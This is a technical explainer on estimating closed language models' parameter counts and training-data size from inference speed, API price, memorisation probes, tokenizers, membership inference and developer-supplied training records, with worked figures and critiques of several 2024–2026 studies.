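The formula uses active parameters because the chip doesn't have to read experts that a token doesn't use. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes of memory, but generating one token requires reading only about 37 gigabytes. On 16 H100s, reading the active parameters would take 0.7 milliseconds and reading all of them would take 12.7 milliseconds. Adding more idle experts wouldn't slow down a lone user, so speed puts no upper limit on the total parameter count. Estimating the total requires other evidence, such as how many obscure facts the model has memorised.

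A commercial service rarely has a lone user, however. It processes a batch of many users' tokens at once, and different tokens need different experts. If each token picks its experts at random, the share of experts that the chips must read at each step is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is the number of experts divided by the number that each token uses, and b is the number of users in the batch. For DeepSeek-V3, where each token picks 8 of 256 experts, s is 32. A batch of one needs 3% of the experts, a batch of 32 needs 64%, and a batch of 100 needs 96%. In large batches, then, the model runs at a speed that reflects nearly all its parameters, and an outsider who assumes that the chips read only the active ones could overestimate the active count by up to 18 times.

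Several chips can also share a model. Eight chips can each hold an eighth of it and read their parts at the same time, but they have to exchange results several times per layer, and the delays grow with the number of chips. Erdil (2025), the technical paper behind Epoch AI's page, models this trade-off. Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter runs fastest on about 26 H100s, and adding more would slow it down. With 26, reading the parameters takes 1.6 milliseconds per token and the exchanges take 2.6, for a maximum of about 235 tokens per second.

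When a provider uses the fastest setup for each model, speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count. Google's best times for the 8, 62 and 540 billion parameter versions of PaLM were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, which fit this rule well. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B on Nvidia chips, Erdil predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter one. The fastest provider on Nvidia chips reached about 150 for Llama 3 70B.

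A speed of 150 tokens per second implies 57 billion parameters, which is close to the actual 70 billion. But this estimate compares models from the same family on the same kind of chip, and an outsider rarely knows as much about a closed model. Under the square-root rule, the size estimate depends on the square of the speed, so a twofold error in speed causes a fourfold error in size.

The choice of rule can matter even more. If the provider uses a fixed number of chips, speed is inversely proportional to size rather than to its square root. Suppose a closed model produces 50 tokens per second and Llama 3 8B produces 400. The estimate is 64 billion parameters if both models run on the same number of chips, and 512 billion if each runs on its fastest setup.

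Several common practices change the speed without changing the model:

| What the outsider fails to notice | Size estimate with a fixed number of chips | Size estimate with the fastest setup |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding (up to 2× faster) | up to 2× too low | up to 4× too low |
| One byte per parameter instead of two | up to 2× too low | about 1.6× too low |
| Specialised chips (5 to 10× faster) | 5 to 10× too low | 25 to 100× too low |

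In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the large model has to read its parameters less often. Epoch AI finds that this can double the speed at no extra cost. Quantisation stores parameters in fewer bytes, so there is less data to read. It helps less in the fastest setups, which spend much of their time on communication between chips. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* reports that specialised chips from Groq and Cerebras often run the same model at 5 to 10 times the speed of an H100.

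Large batches, by contrast, can make a model look larger than it is. A chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch, so adding users doesn't slow generation at first. But each user adds calculations, which eventually take longer than the reading. By Erdil's formula, this happens on an H100 at about 300 users, assuming two bytes per parameter and ignoring the memory that long texts need. With 600 users on the same chips, each gets tokens at half the speed, so the model looks twice as large.

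A provider may choose to offer a slower, cheaper service, so a slow model isn't necessarily a large one. Different clouds can also serve the same model at similar speeds. Artificial Analysis lists 49.6 to 54.1 tokens per second for Claude Opus 4.5 on the services of Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. That agreement makes the speed easy to measure, but an outsider can't infer from it how many chips or which software the providers used.

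### Estimating size from price

Price depends on size because a larger model uses more chip time per token. At two operations per active parameter, Llama 3 70B needs 1.4×10^17 FLOP for a million tokens. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second would finish in 142 seconds. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that time would cost about 8 cents.

Real prices are much higher than the minimum. In 2024 the API provider Fireworks charged 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B, 11 times the minimum. An outsider who assumed perfectly efficient chips and no profit would conclude from that price that the model had 800 billion parameters. Erdil estimates that providers of these models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips, so most of the gap comes from chips sitting idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Providers accept this idle time in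 order to answer each user quickly.

Comparing prices within one provider's range removes only some of this error. Fireworks charged 20 cents for Llama 3 8B and 4.5 times as much for Llama 3 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. Assuming that price is proportional to size would give the larger model 36 billion parameters, about half the true number. The two models also ran at different speeds, and a provider can make a model faster by using more chip time per token. A good estimate therefore has to fit price and speed together.

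Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, against about 55 tokens per second and $30 for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil modelled how quickly and cheaply a provider could run GPT-4, and smaller versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 an hour. The best fit was a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size, with around 200 billion parameters in total. He thought this could easily be off by a factor of two. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, which he took to be 1.8 trillion parameters, so any error in that number would carry over to the estimate.

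The profit margin is a larger source of uncertainty. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and served it at about 60 tokens per second. Erdil calculated that a very well-optimised provider might break even at that price and speed with the original GPT-4. Because he expected Anthropic to charge a substantial margin, he guessed that Sonnet had 400 billion parameters. Much of the difference between that guess and GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters therefore comes from his assumption about profit, which can't be tested from the public price. A developer could also sell below cost to attract customers, which would make its model look smaller than it is.

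Price can also reflect commercial policy more than cost. Artificial Analysis gives the same average price for Claude Opus 4.5, $3.85 per million tokens, on all four clouds that offer it, although the clouds differ in response time and probably in hardware.

OpenAI confirmed Carlini and colleagues' result, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to have released parameter counts for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best evidence about the accuracy of these methods therefore comes from open models such as Llama 3. Even if the estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is correct, its training compute remains uncertain, because it could be a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. With DeepSeek-V3's ratio of active to total parameters, only about 11 billion would be active.

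## Estimating a closed model's size from what it has memorised

Unlike speed and price, a model's recall depends little on the provider's chips or business decisions, because the model gives much the same answers on any chip. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, and each can hold only limited information, so a model that recalls many facts must have many parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, any expert can hold facts, so recall also reflects the idle experts, which don't affect the model's width or its speed for a lone user.

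### How much a parameter can store

A model can compress some of what it learns. Once it has learned a procedure for adding numbers, it needn't store the answer to every sum. But no procedure gives the founding year of a particular town, so the model has to store the year itself. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, works out roughly what this costs. If a model has learned only that an institution dates from between 1500 and 2025, about 500 years are possible. Picking out one of them takes about 9 bits, since nine yes-or-no choices distinguish 512 possibilities. The number of facts a model recalls therefore sets a lower bound on its size:

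parameters ≥ bits stored ÷ bits per parameter

Researchers measure how many bits each parameter can store by training models on data whose information content they control. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (not the Li above) used invented biographies and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) adds that these models reached 2 bits when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random data, which have no patterns and so can be predicted only by memorising them. The amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure varies with the set-up, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits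 per parameter from a similar experiment on a different family of small models.

The safe way to get a lower bound on a model's size is to assume the highest capacity per parameter. A model that has memorised 10 billion facts of 9 bits each would need 45 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter, but only 25 billion at 3.6 bits. If the provider stores each parameter in 8 bits, the only certain limit is 8 bits of information per parameter, which gives a lower bound of about 11 billion parameters.

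An outsider can't count everything a model has memorised, and some of its parameters store grammar and skills instead of facts. In practice, researchers therefore test the model on a sample of what it might have memorised and compare its score with those of open models of known size. The capacity argument explains why the score should rise with size, but the estimate comes from the comparison.

### Li's knowledge questions

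Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, published his method in April 2026 and revised it after two researchers found problems. The method uses 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of 200. They range from the capital of Norway in the easiest tier to the country where Tadekho Hill is (Canada) in the hardest. About a quarter of the questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one supporting detail, such as a paper or a co-author. A correct field without a correct detail earns half a point.

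OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of the questions it proposed fell into the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li asked for. Because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't memorised, Li took most of the harder questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from academic records.

Six "landmark" models determine a question's tier. Five are open models with 0.5 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and the sixth is Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if Qwen 3 235B answers it correctly and the next smaller landmark, Qwen 3 32B, doesn't. The seventh tier holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which is usually a sign that the question is ambiguous.

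Another model marks the answers, and a model's overall score, A, is the average of its seven tier scores. Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models, using the logarithm of their total parameters. In the revised version the line is

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

where N is in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. The logarithm fits because a few facts appear on the web very often and a great many appear rarely, so a model has to grow by a large factor to reach the next band of rarer facts.

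To estimate a closed model's size, Li turns the formula round:

N = 10^((A − 0.242) ÷ 0.159)

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. Because the estimate grows exponentially with the score, an error of one percentage point changes it by about 16%, and an error of five points changes it by a factor of two.

The line fits the open models well, with size accounting for 91% of the variation in their scores (R² = 0.910). To test it, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line to the rest and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was 1.48×, and 72% of the estimates were within 2× of the true size. The 90% interval is about 3.2× either way, close to the narrowest of Epoch AI's three bands.

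Some individual errors were much larger. The method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron 70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times too high, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion instead of 109 billion. The published errors also exclude models that Li removed because they refused unusually often or because post-training had damaged them. From a trillion parameters upwards, the line is based on open models of only two sizes, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 is an extrapolation.

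### How scoring rules changed the estimates

The April version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, who give only their first names, reran Li's code and published the results as *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026). The April version took off a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that guessed at everything could score below zero on a hard tier. Li wrote that he kept these negative scores, but his code set them to zero.

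This floor raised the average score of models with under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05, but raised that of models above 500 billion only from 0.51 to 0.57. This made the fitted line shallower, so it reaches a frontier model's score only at a very large size. When Benjamin and Lawrence removed the floor, R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815 and the 90% interval widened from 3.0× to 5.7×.

They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, including about a quarter of those on computer scientists, who often share a name with another researcher. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Removing these questions and the floor cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence present this as a sign that the method is unreliable,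 not as a better estimate of the model's size.

Their results for open models support that caution. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, came out at 589 billion in the April version and 564 billion after the corrections, so both estimates were close. But Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion, came out at 3.1 trillion in the April version, about three times too high, and 680 billion after the corrections, about a third too low. Kimi K2.5 is a poor test because it was one of the landmarks, but few other open models are as close in size to the frontier models.

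Li replied that he had produced the paper, code and dataset with AI agents in about four days, without outside review. He listed what his data gave for GPT-5.5 under other scoring rules, in trillions of parameters:

| Points for a wrong answer | Fitted on all 89 open models | Fitted on the 37 mixture-of-experts models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| −0.5, with the floor | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| −0.5, without the floor | 3.1 | 4.2 |
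| −1, with the floor (April version) | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| −1, without the floor | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The April version reported 9.7 trillion, not 8.8, because it used the higher score from GPT-5.5's thinking mode. The estimates in the table run from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and the highest comes from the worst fit, with an R² of 0.673. Li accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

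The revised version scores wrong answers as zero, so no score can be negative and the floor no longer matters. Li also removed 89 ambiguous questions. His central estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, and his range is now 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. He dropped the penalty so that nobody could adjust it to get the answer they want, which is sensible, but this doesn't make the result less sensitive to the scoring rule. In the revised data, other combinations of penalty and floor still give estimates from 1.0 to 4.9 trillion. A penalty of a quarter point without the floor fits the open models slightly better than Li's rule (an R² of 0.931) and gives 3.0 trillion.

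Three of Li's claims held in all of Benjamin and Lawrence's tests. Recall rises with the logarithm of size, by about 15 points per tenfold increase, whether they fitted small models, large models or one type of architecture. Total parameters also predict recall better than active parameters do, though by less than Li's figures suggest. The R² was 0.79 for total parameters and 0.51 for active ones, but the median errors in estimating size were closer, at 1.49× and 1.69×.

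The third claim is that recall at a given size doesn't improve over time. In the revised version, Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of equal size, scores on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the trend may well be zero. The "Densing Law", which holds that models need ever fewer parameters for the same ability, would imply a rise of about 1.3 points a month. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, models of equal size gained about 2 points a month.

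This result makes recall useful for checking a claimed size, because an outsider can compare a new model with reference models from two years earlier without guessing how much training methods have improved since. The correction may not be zero, though. At the top of Li's interval, a year's difference in release date would add 4 points, enough to make a model look 1.8 times as large.

### Predicting the next word of famous texts

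*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) describes a method that avoids marking answers. It gives a model a few words from a famous text, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible or the United States Constitution, and asks for the next word. Almost every developer's training data should include these texts many times over, so differences in recall should come mainly from differences in model size.

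Nikolić took random passages from 37 famous texts, 100 per text at each of six lengths from 4 to 24 words. The software prompts the model for the next word using five different wordings and counts the passage as correct if any of the five gets the right word. Nikolić also included four recent, obscure texts to measure how well the model predicts ordinary writing that it probably hasn't memorised. Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts but usually under a million output tokens, far fewer than the 200 billion tokens NightVision needs.

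The result is 444 accuracy figures per model. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, combines them into one weighted score, z, chosen so that it separates the models as widely as possible. Nikolić fitted the scores of 19 open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, none of them mixture-of-experts models, to the formula

N = 41.2 × e^(0.617 z)

with N again in billions. The R² was 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, all 19 estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. Nineteen is a small sample, however, and above 124 billion parameters it has only two models, both with 405 billion and both from the Hermes series. Leaving out one of them still leaves a close relative in the fit.

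A further test compares two models directly and classes one as larger if it predicts the 37 famous texts better than the other, consistently enough to rule out chance. Across all pairs of the 19 models, about 91% of these classifications were right, and the test found 87% of the true differences in size.

For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić estimates only a minimum size, because the formula comes from models that use all their parameters for every prediction. The lower bound is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest reference model that the model clearly beats, whichever is greater. On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound was never above the true total. These are six of them, in billions of parameters:

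| Model | True total | Formula's estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 | 302 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 670 | 434 | 405 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 667 | 405 |
| GLM-5 | 744 | 444 | 222 |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 300 | 89 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 | 198 | 111 |

The bounds range from 11% to 86% of the true size. The formula's estimate for WizardLM-2 was 1.7 times too high, although Nikolić argues that it shouldn't overestimate mixture-of-experts models because they can't recall more than ordinary models of the same total size. The bound was valid only because the estimate was halved. It's encouraging that the bound held in sixteen cases, but that doesn't guarantee that halving the estimate is always cautious enough.

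Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models. The lower bounds included 433 billion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 217 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.3, and 111 billion for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The comparison test can't give a bound above 405 billion because no reference model is larger, so models that share that bound may differ in size.

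Nikolić suggests that OpenAI has stopped making its models larger and improves them in other ways, because three of the bounds are equal at 111 billion. This is weak evidence, because if one bound captures 11% of a model's size and another captures 86%, two models with the same bound could differ in size by a factor of eight.

The bound for GPT-4o is consistent with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters, which is based on the model's speed and price. Li's formula gives about 390 billion from GPT-4o's score of 65.4%, so the three methods agree to within a factor of about four. For GPT-4, which scored 68.6%, the formula gives 620 billion, about a third of the 1.8 trillion that Erdil assumed.

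### Refusals and guesses

A model that has memorised a fact may still decline to state it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of Li's fifth-tier questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%, from which Li's formula estimates 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. This 22-fold difference probably comes mostly from a change in how readily the models answer. Nikolić's lower bound for Sonnet 4 is 405 billion, eight times Li's figure. Li treats his estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

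Guessing, by contrast, raises the estimate. When GPT-4.1 doesn't give a correct answer in the harder tiers, it almost always gives a wrong one instead of saying it doesn't know. With no penalty for errors, its lucky guesses count in full, and Li estimates 2.2 trillion parameters. A two-point penalty lowers this to 1.3 trillion and raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which refuses more often, from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion. The penalty therefore determines which of the two looks larger. The fit to the open models doesn't show whether to apply it, because the line fits them almost equally well with or without it.

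Nikolić's prompts mostly avoid the problem of refusals because they ask for a single word, and one of the five wordings tells the model to give its best guess if unsure. The method gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a higher bound than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku (49 billion against 35 billion), while Li's scores imply that the newer model is less than half the size of the older one.

### Thinking mode

Many models can write out reasoning, or "think", before they answer, and this changes their recall. Li tested 30 models with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised the scores of 18 models, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 points, which makes a model look about 1.4 times as large. Some changes were much bigger. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, enough to make it look 12 times as large, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, which makes it look about a fifth of the size. Li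 attributes the losses largely to models becoming more cautious and refusing more often when they think.

The gains were largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. This suggests that thinking helps a model find facts it has stored but doesn't add any, as the capacity argument predicts. Thinking still distorts the size estimate, because the same model scores differently with and without it. Li's table of closed models uses the higher score, which pushes the estimates up.

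Benjamin and Lawrence found that some of the apparent effect of thinking came from the scoring. In the April version, thinking made Claude Opus 4.6 look 2.2 times as large, but only 1.2 times after their corrections. For xAI's Grok 4.20, the ratio fell only from 4.9 to 3.9. A checker can avoid the problem by testing all models with thinking off, as Nikolić does, but this excludes models that don't allow thinking to be turned off, including Google's Gemini Pro models and OpenAI's o-series.

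### Training data

What a model recalls also depends on its training data. Repetition mattered in the capacity experiments, and Li's results show a similar effect outside the laboratory. For example, models recall the names of famous bridges better than their opening years, because many pages that mention a bridge leave out the year. A model will therefore look smaller than it is if its developer filters out obscure web pages. Nikolić warns that the same is true of models trained on specialised data, and of models that forgot general text during extensive later training on a narrow subject such as code.

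Synthetic text has a similar effect. A model can write down only the facts it has memorised, and developers often generate text to teach skills such as mathematics, so a model trained on synthetic text instead of web pages sees rare facts less often. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 may be an example. Li found that it gives the same wrong answers as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and other models unusually often, and suggests that Baidu trained it heavily on text from several models. Nikolić's formula estimates that the version with 300 billion parameters has only 89 billion. This is only weak evidence that synthetic text lowered the estimate, since the formula underestimated MiMo-V2-Pro by even more. If developers come to rely more on synthetic text, estimates based on recall will fall even if models keep growing.

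Missing facts don't invalidate a lower bound, but they make it less useful for catching a developer who under-reports. Such a developer could make a model look smaller by training it to refuse obscure questions or unlearn famous texts. Nikolić doesn't claim that the method would withstand deliberate hiding.

### From total parameters to training compute

Recall gives the total number of parameters, but the 6ND rule uses the number of active ones. For the open mixture-of-experts models discussed earlier, the total is 18 to 33 times the active count. If GPT-5.5 is also a mixture-of-experts model and has a similar ratio, Li's range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion total parameters implies between 45 and 840 billion active ones. By the 6ND rule, a model at the bottom of that range would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 37 trillion training tokens, and one at the top after 2 trillion.

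## Estimating how many tokens a model was trained on

The number of training tokens is harder to check than the number of parameters because the weights don't contain it, and any error in it produces a proportional error in the compute estimate. If an outsider knows that a model has exactly 37 billion active parameters but can only place its training tokens between 5 and 50 trillion, the compute estimate ranges from 1.1×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP. That range is too wide to tell which side of the AI Act's threshold the model is on.

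The token count is the amount of distinct text multiplied by the number of times the model trained on it. Most outside evidence concerns only the distinct text. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's figures, describes them as counts of unique data points. For Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter science model that Meta released in 2022, Epoch AI lists 110 billion tokens and 3.2×10^23 FLOP. Putting 110 billion tokens into the 6ND rule gives 7.9×10^22 FLOP, a quarter of the listed compute, because Meta trained the model on the same text about four times.

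### How much text exists

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates the most public text a developer could collect. Its revised version, with figures for 2024, puts Google's index at about 250 billion web pages. It takes the average page size from Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use, where a page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or 1,750 tokens at four bytes per token. Multiplying gives about 440 trillion tokens. The median estimate is 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each input.

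| Stock of text | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

These figures set only a loose limit on how much distinct public text a model can have seen. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens equal about 3% of the indexed web. Training a model of V3's design once on the whole indexed web would take 1.1×10^26 FLOP, 34 times as much as V3's pretraining took.

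Developers discard most web text because it is repetitive or badly written. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use 10 to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens of the median estimate for the indexed web. This is a limit on how much text is worth using, and a developer could exceed it by training on worse text.

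A model can train on more tokens than the stock contains by repeating the data, and every pass counts towards compute. Each extra pass helps less, and the researchers give one to four passes as typical. The stock also excludes text written by models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, which is about 46 trillion tokens a year, or three times DeepSeek-V3's training data.

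### What developers disclose

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum that the summary must contain. For text, developers choose one of three size ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. They may instead give an approximate size in another unit, and they may leave out datasets that keep changing. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, the ranges describe the extent of the training without giving away trade secrets.

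The middle range covers four orders of magnitude, and the top one, which includes Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, has no upper limit. But the top range sets a useful minimum. A model with 167 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after 10 trillion tokens. If a developer ticks "more than 10 trillion" for a larger model, an outsider can conclude that the model is over the threshold, provided it trained on all the text at least once. The middle range doesn't set a maximum, because the form asks for the size of the data and a developer can train on the same data many times. The Commission's example of a developer who trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times would presumably fall in this range.

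When a developer says nothing more, an outsider can look at similar models. Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes runs to August 2025. Its entries for 2025 range from 7.5 to 36 trillion tokens, with a median of 16 trillion, excluding OpenAI's two models and one built mainly for images. The table lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 23 trillion tokens and gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, although both came out on the same day. It seems more likely that someone calculated these counts from estimates of compute than that OpenAI trained the larger model on over six times as much text. If so, using them to check the models' compute would be circular.

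Villalobos and colleagues openly estimate tokens from compute when they have no other figure. They assume that developers follow a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the 6ND rule and solving for D gives

D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, they start from about 5×10^25 FLOP and get 13 trillion tokens. This is reasonable for forecasting demand for data, which is their purpose, but a checker can't use the token count to test the compute figure it was calculated from. Many developers also don't follow the rule of thumb. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V3 on 400 per active parameter.

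### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data. Models usually predict text they trained on better than new text, but they also predict ordinary text well even if it's new to them. The tester therefore has to know how well a similar model would predict the same text without having trained on it. In the strongest tests, researchers train many reference models on random halves of a pool of text, so about half of the models train on any given passage. They then check whether the target model's loss on the passage is more like the losses of the models that trained on it or of those that didn't.

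*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested membership inference on web text by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The test's AUC, the probability that it ranks a passage from the training data above one from outside it, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. For models trained on their data once, as large models commonly are, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70.

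Each of these tests used 128 reference models, so testing a frontier model this way would cost over a hundred times as much as training it. Cheaper tests without reference models often do little better than guessing. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for them, but Hayes and colleagues point out that those studies took their unseen texts from after the model's training cutoff. The tests may have been detecting differences between old and new writing.

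A weak test could estimate what share of a known corpus a model trained on, since errors on individual passages average out. Suppose a test flags 40% of the passages that a model trained on and 20% of those it didn't. If it flags 30% of a corpus, the model trained on about half of that corpus. But the tester has to know both rates for that particular model, which requires reference models. The estimate also leaves out private and licensed text that the tester can't obtain, so it is at best a lower bound on the amount of distinct text in the training data.

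Hayes and colleagues also found that repetition makes training data easier to identify. They trained one 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.62 after one pass and 0.74 after two. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

An outsider can't infer the number of passes from such a score alone, because other things affect it too. The same 140-million-parameter design scored about 0.68 after one pass in a different experiment, and the researchers attribute the gap to different learning rates, which set how much each batch changes the parameters. That gap is almost as large as the effect of the second pass on the smaller model. Passages from late in training are also easier to identify, so a test would tend to miss text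 that the model saw early.

Extraction tests give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it produces the rest. A long exact match is good evidence that the model trained on the text, and probably on many copies of it. A failure is very weak evidence that the model didn't train on the text. Of the 1,000 passages that a membership test by Hayes and colleagues rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. To extract even the easiest of the 713 with a 90% chance of success, a tester would need more than 230,000 attempts.

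### What a tokenizer shows

Developers often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can predict their bills. Most tokenizers come from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text. It merges that pair into a new token and repeats the search, usually tens of thousands of times. The published tokenizer includes the list of merges in order.

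Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this list to work out which kinds of text the sample contained. They count pairs in their own examples of each language or category, then look for the mixture in which every merge was the most common pair when its turn came. For each merge m and every rival pair p, the mixture should satisfy

Σ (share of category × count of m in category) ≥ Σ (share of category × count of p in category)

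They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The estimated shares were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages, and about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and academic papers. For commercial tokenizers, the method gives estimates of 39% non-English text for GPT-4o and 63% code for GPT-3.5.

The method can't estimate how much text the tokenizer was trained on. Training it on ten times as much of the same mixture would multiply both sides of the inequality by ten, so it would have the same merges in the same order. The tokenizer's training text may also differ from the model's. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's choice of text.

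The data mixture could indirectly limit the estimate of a dataset's size if one type of data is scarce. If 5% of a model's training tokens were in a language with only 100 billion tokens of public text, the whole dataset could hold at most 2 trillion tokens without repetition. This limit holds only if the model's training data had the same mixture as the sample used to train the tokenizer.

### Reading dataset size from weights

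Researchers have recovered the size of a dataset from the weights alone in one narrow case. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) studied fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. These additional weights had larger singular values (the measure of variation used earlier to find a model's width) when the model was trained on fewer images. The researchers suggest this happens because a model overfits faster to a small set.

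To turn this pattern into an estimate, they fine-tuned 75 to 90 reference models on datasets of known size. For each layer of a new model, their software finds the reference layer with the most similar singular values and notes the size of the dataset used to fine-tune that reference model. The estimate is the most common size across all the layers.

| Possible dataset sizes (images) | Average error (images) | Exactly right |
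|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.36 | 69% |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 42 | 92% |

The accuracy in the last row is high partly because the software chooses among only five widely spaced sizes. The researchers also kept the other training settings fixed when they studied the pattern, so the results don't show whether the method could distinguish a larger dataset from more passes over a smaller one.

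No comparable method appears to exist for pretraining. Salama and colleagues could isolate the effect of fine-tuning because LoRA stores it separately from the original weights, whereas pretraining starts from random numbers that an outsider doesn't have. Their reference models were also cheap to train and used the same training settings as the models under test. Reference models for a frontier language model would each cost about as much as the original, and the outsider would have to guess the learning rate and other settings that also affect the size of the weights. The largest dataset in the experiment had 1,000 images, while a modern language model trains on more than 10 trillion tokens. The most practical evidence from the model itself is therefore its loss on held-out text, which gives a rough token count.

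### Records that the developer supplies

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer support its reported token count by giving a verifier the training data in order, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so each checkpoint should show this effect most strongly for the data that came immediately before. The verifier tests this on about 1% of the data, using about 1.3% of the original training compute, and retrains any stretch that looks suspicious. The developer also has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, which makes it very hard to construct a false history that ends in the same model. In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2,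 the tests detected when a developer claimed more data than it had used.

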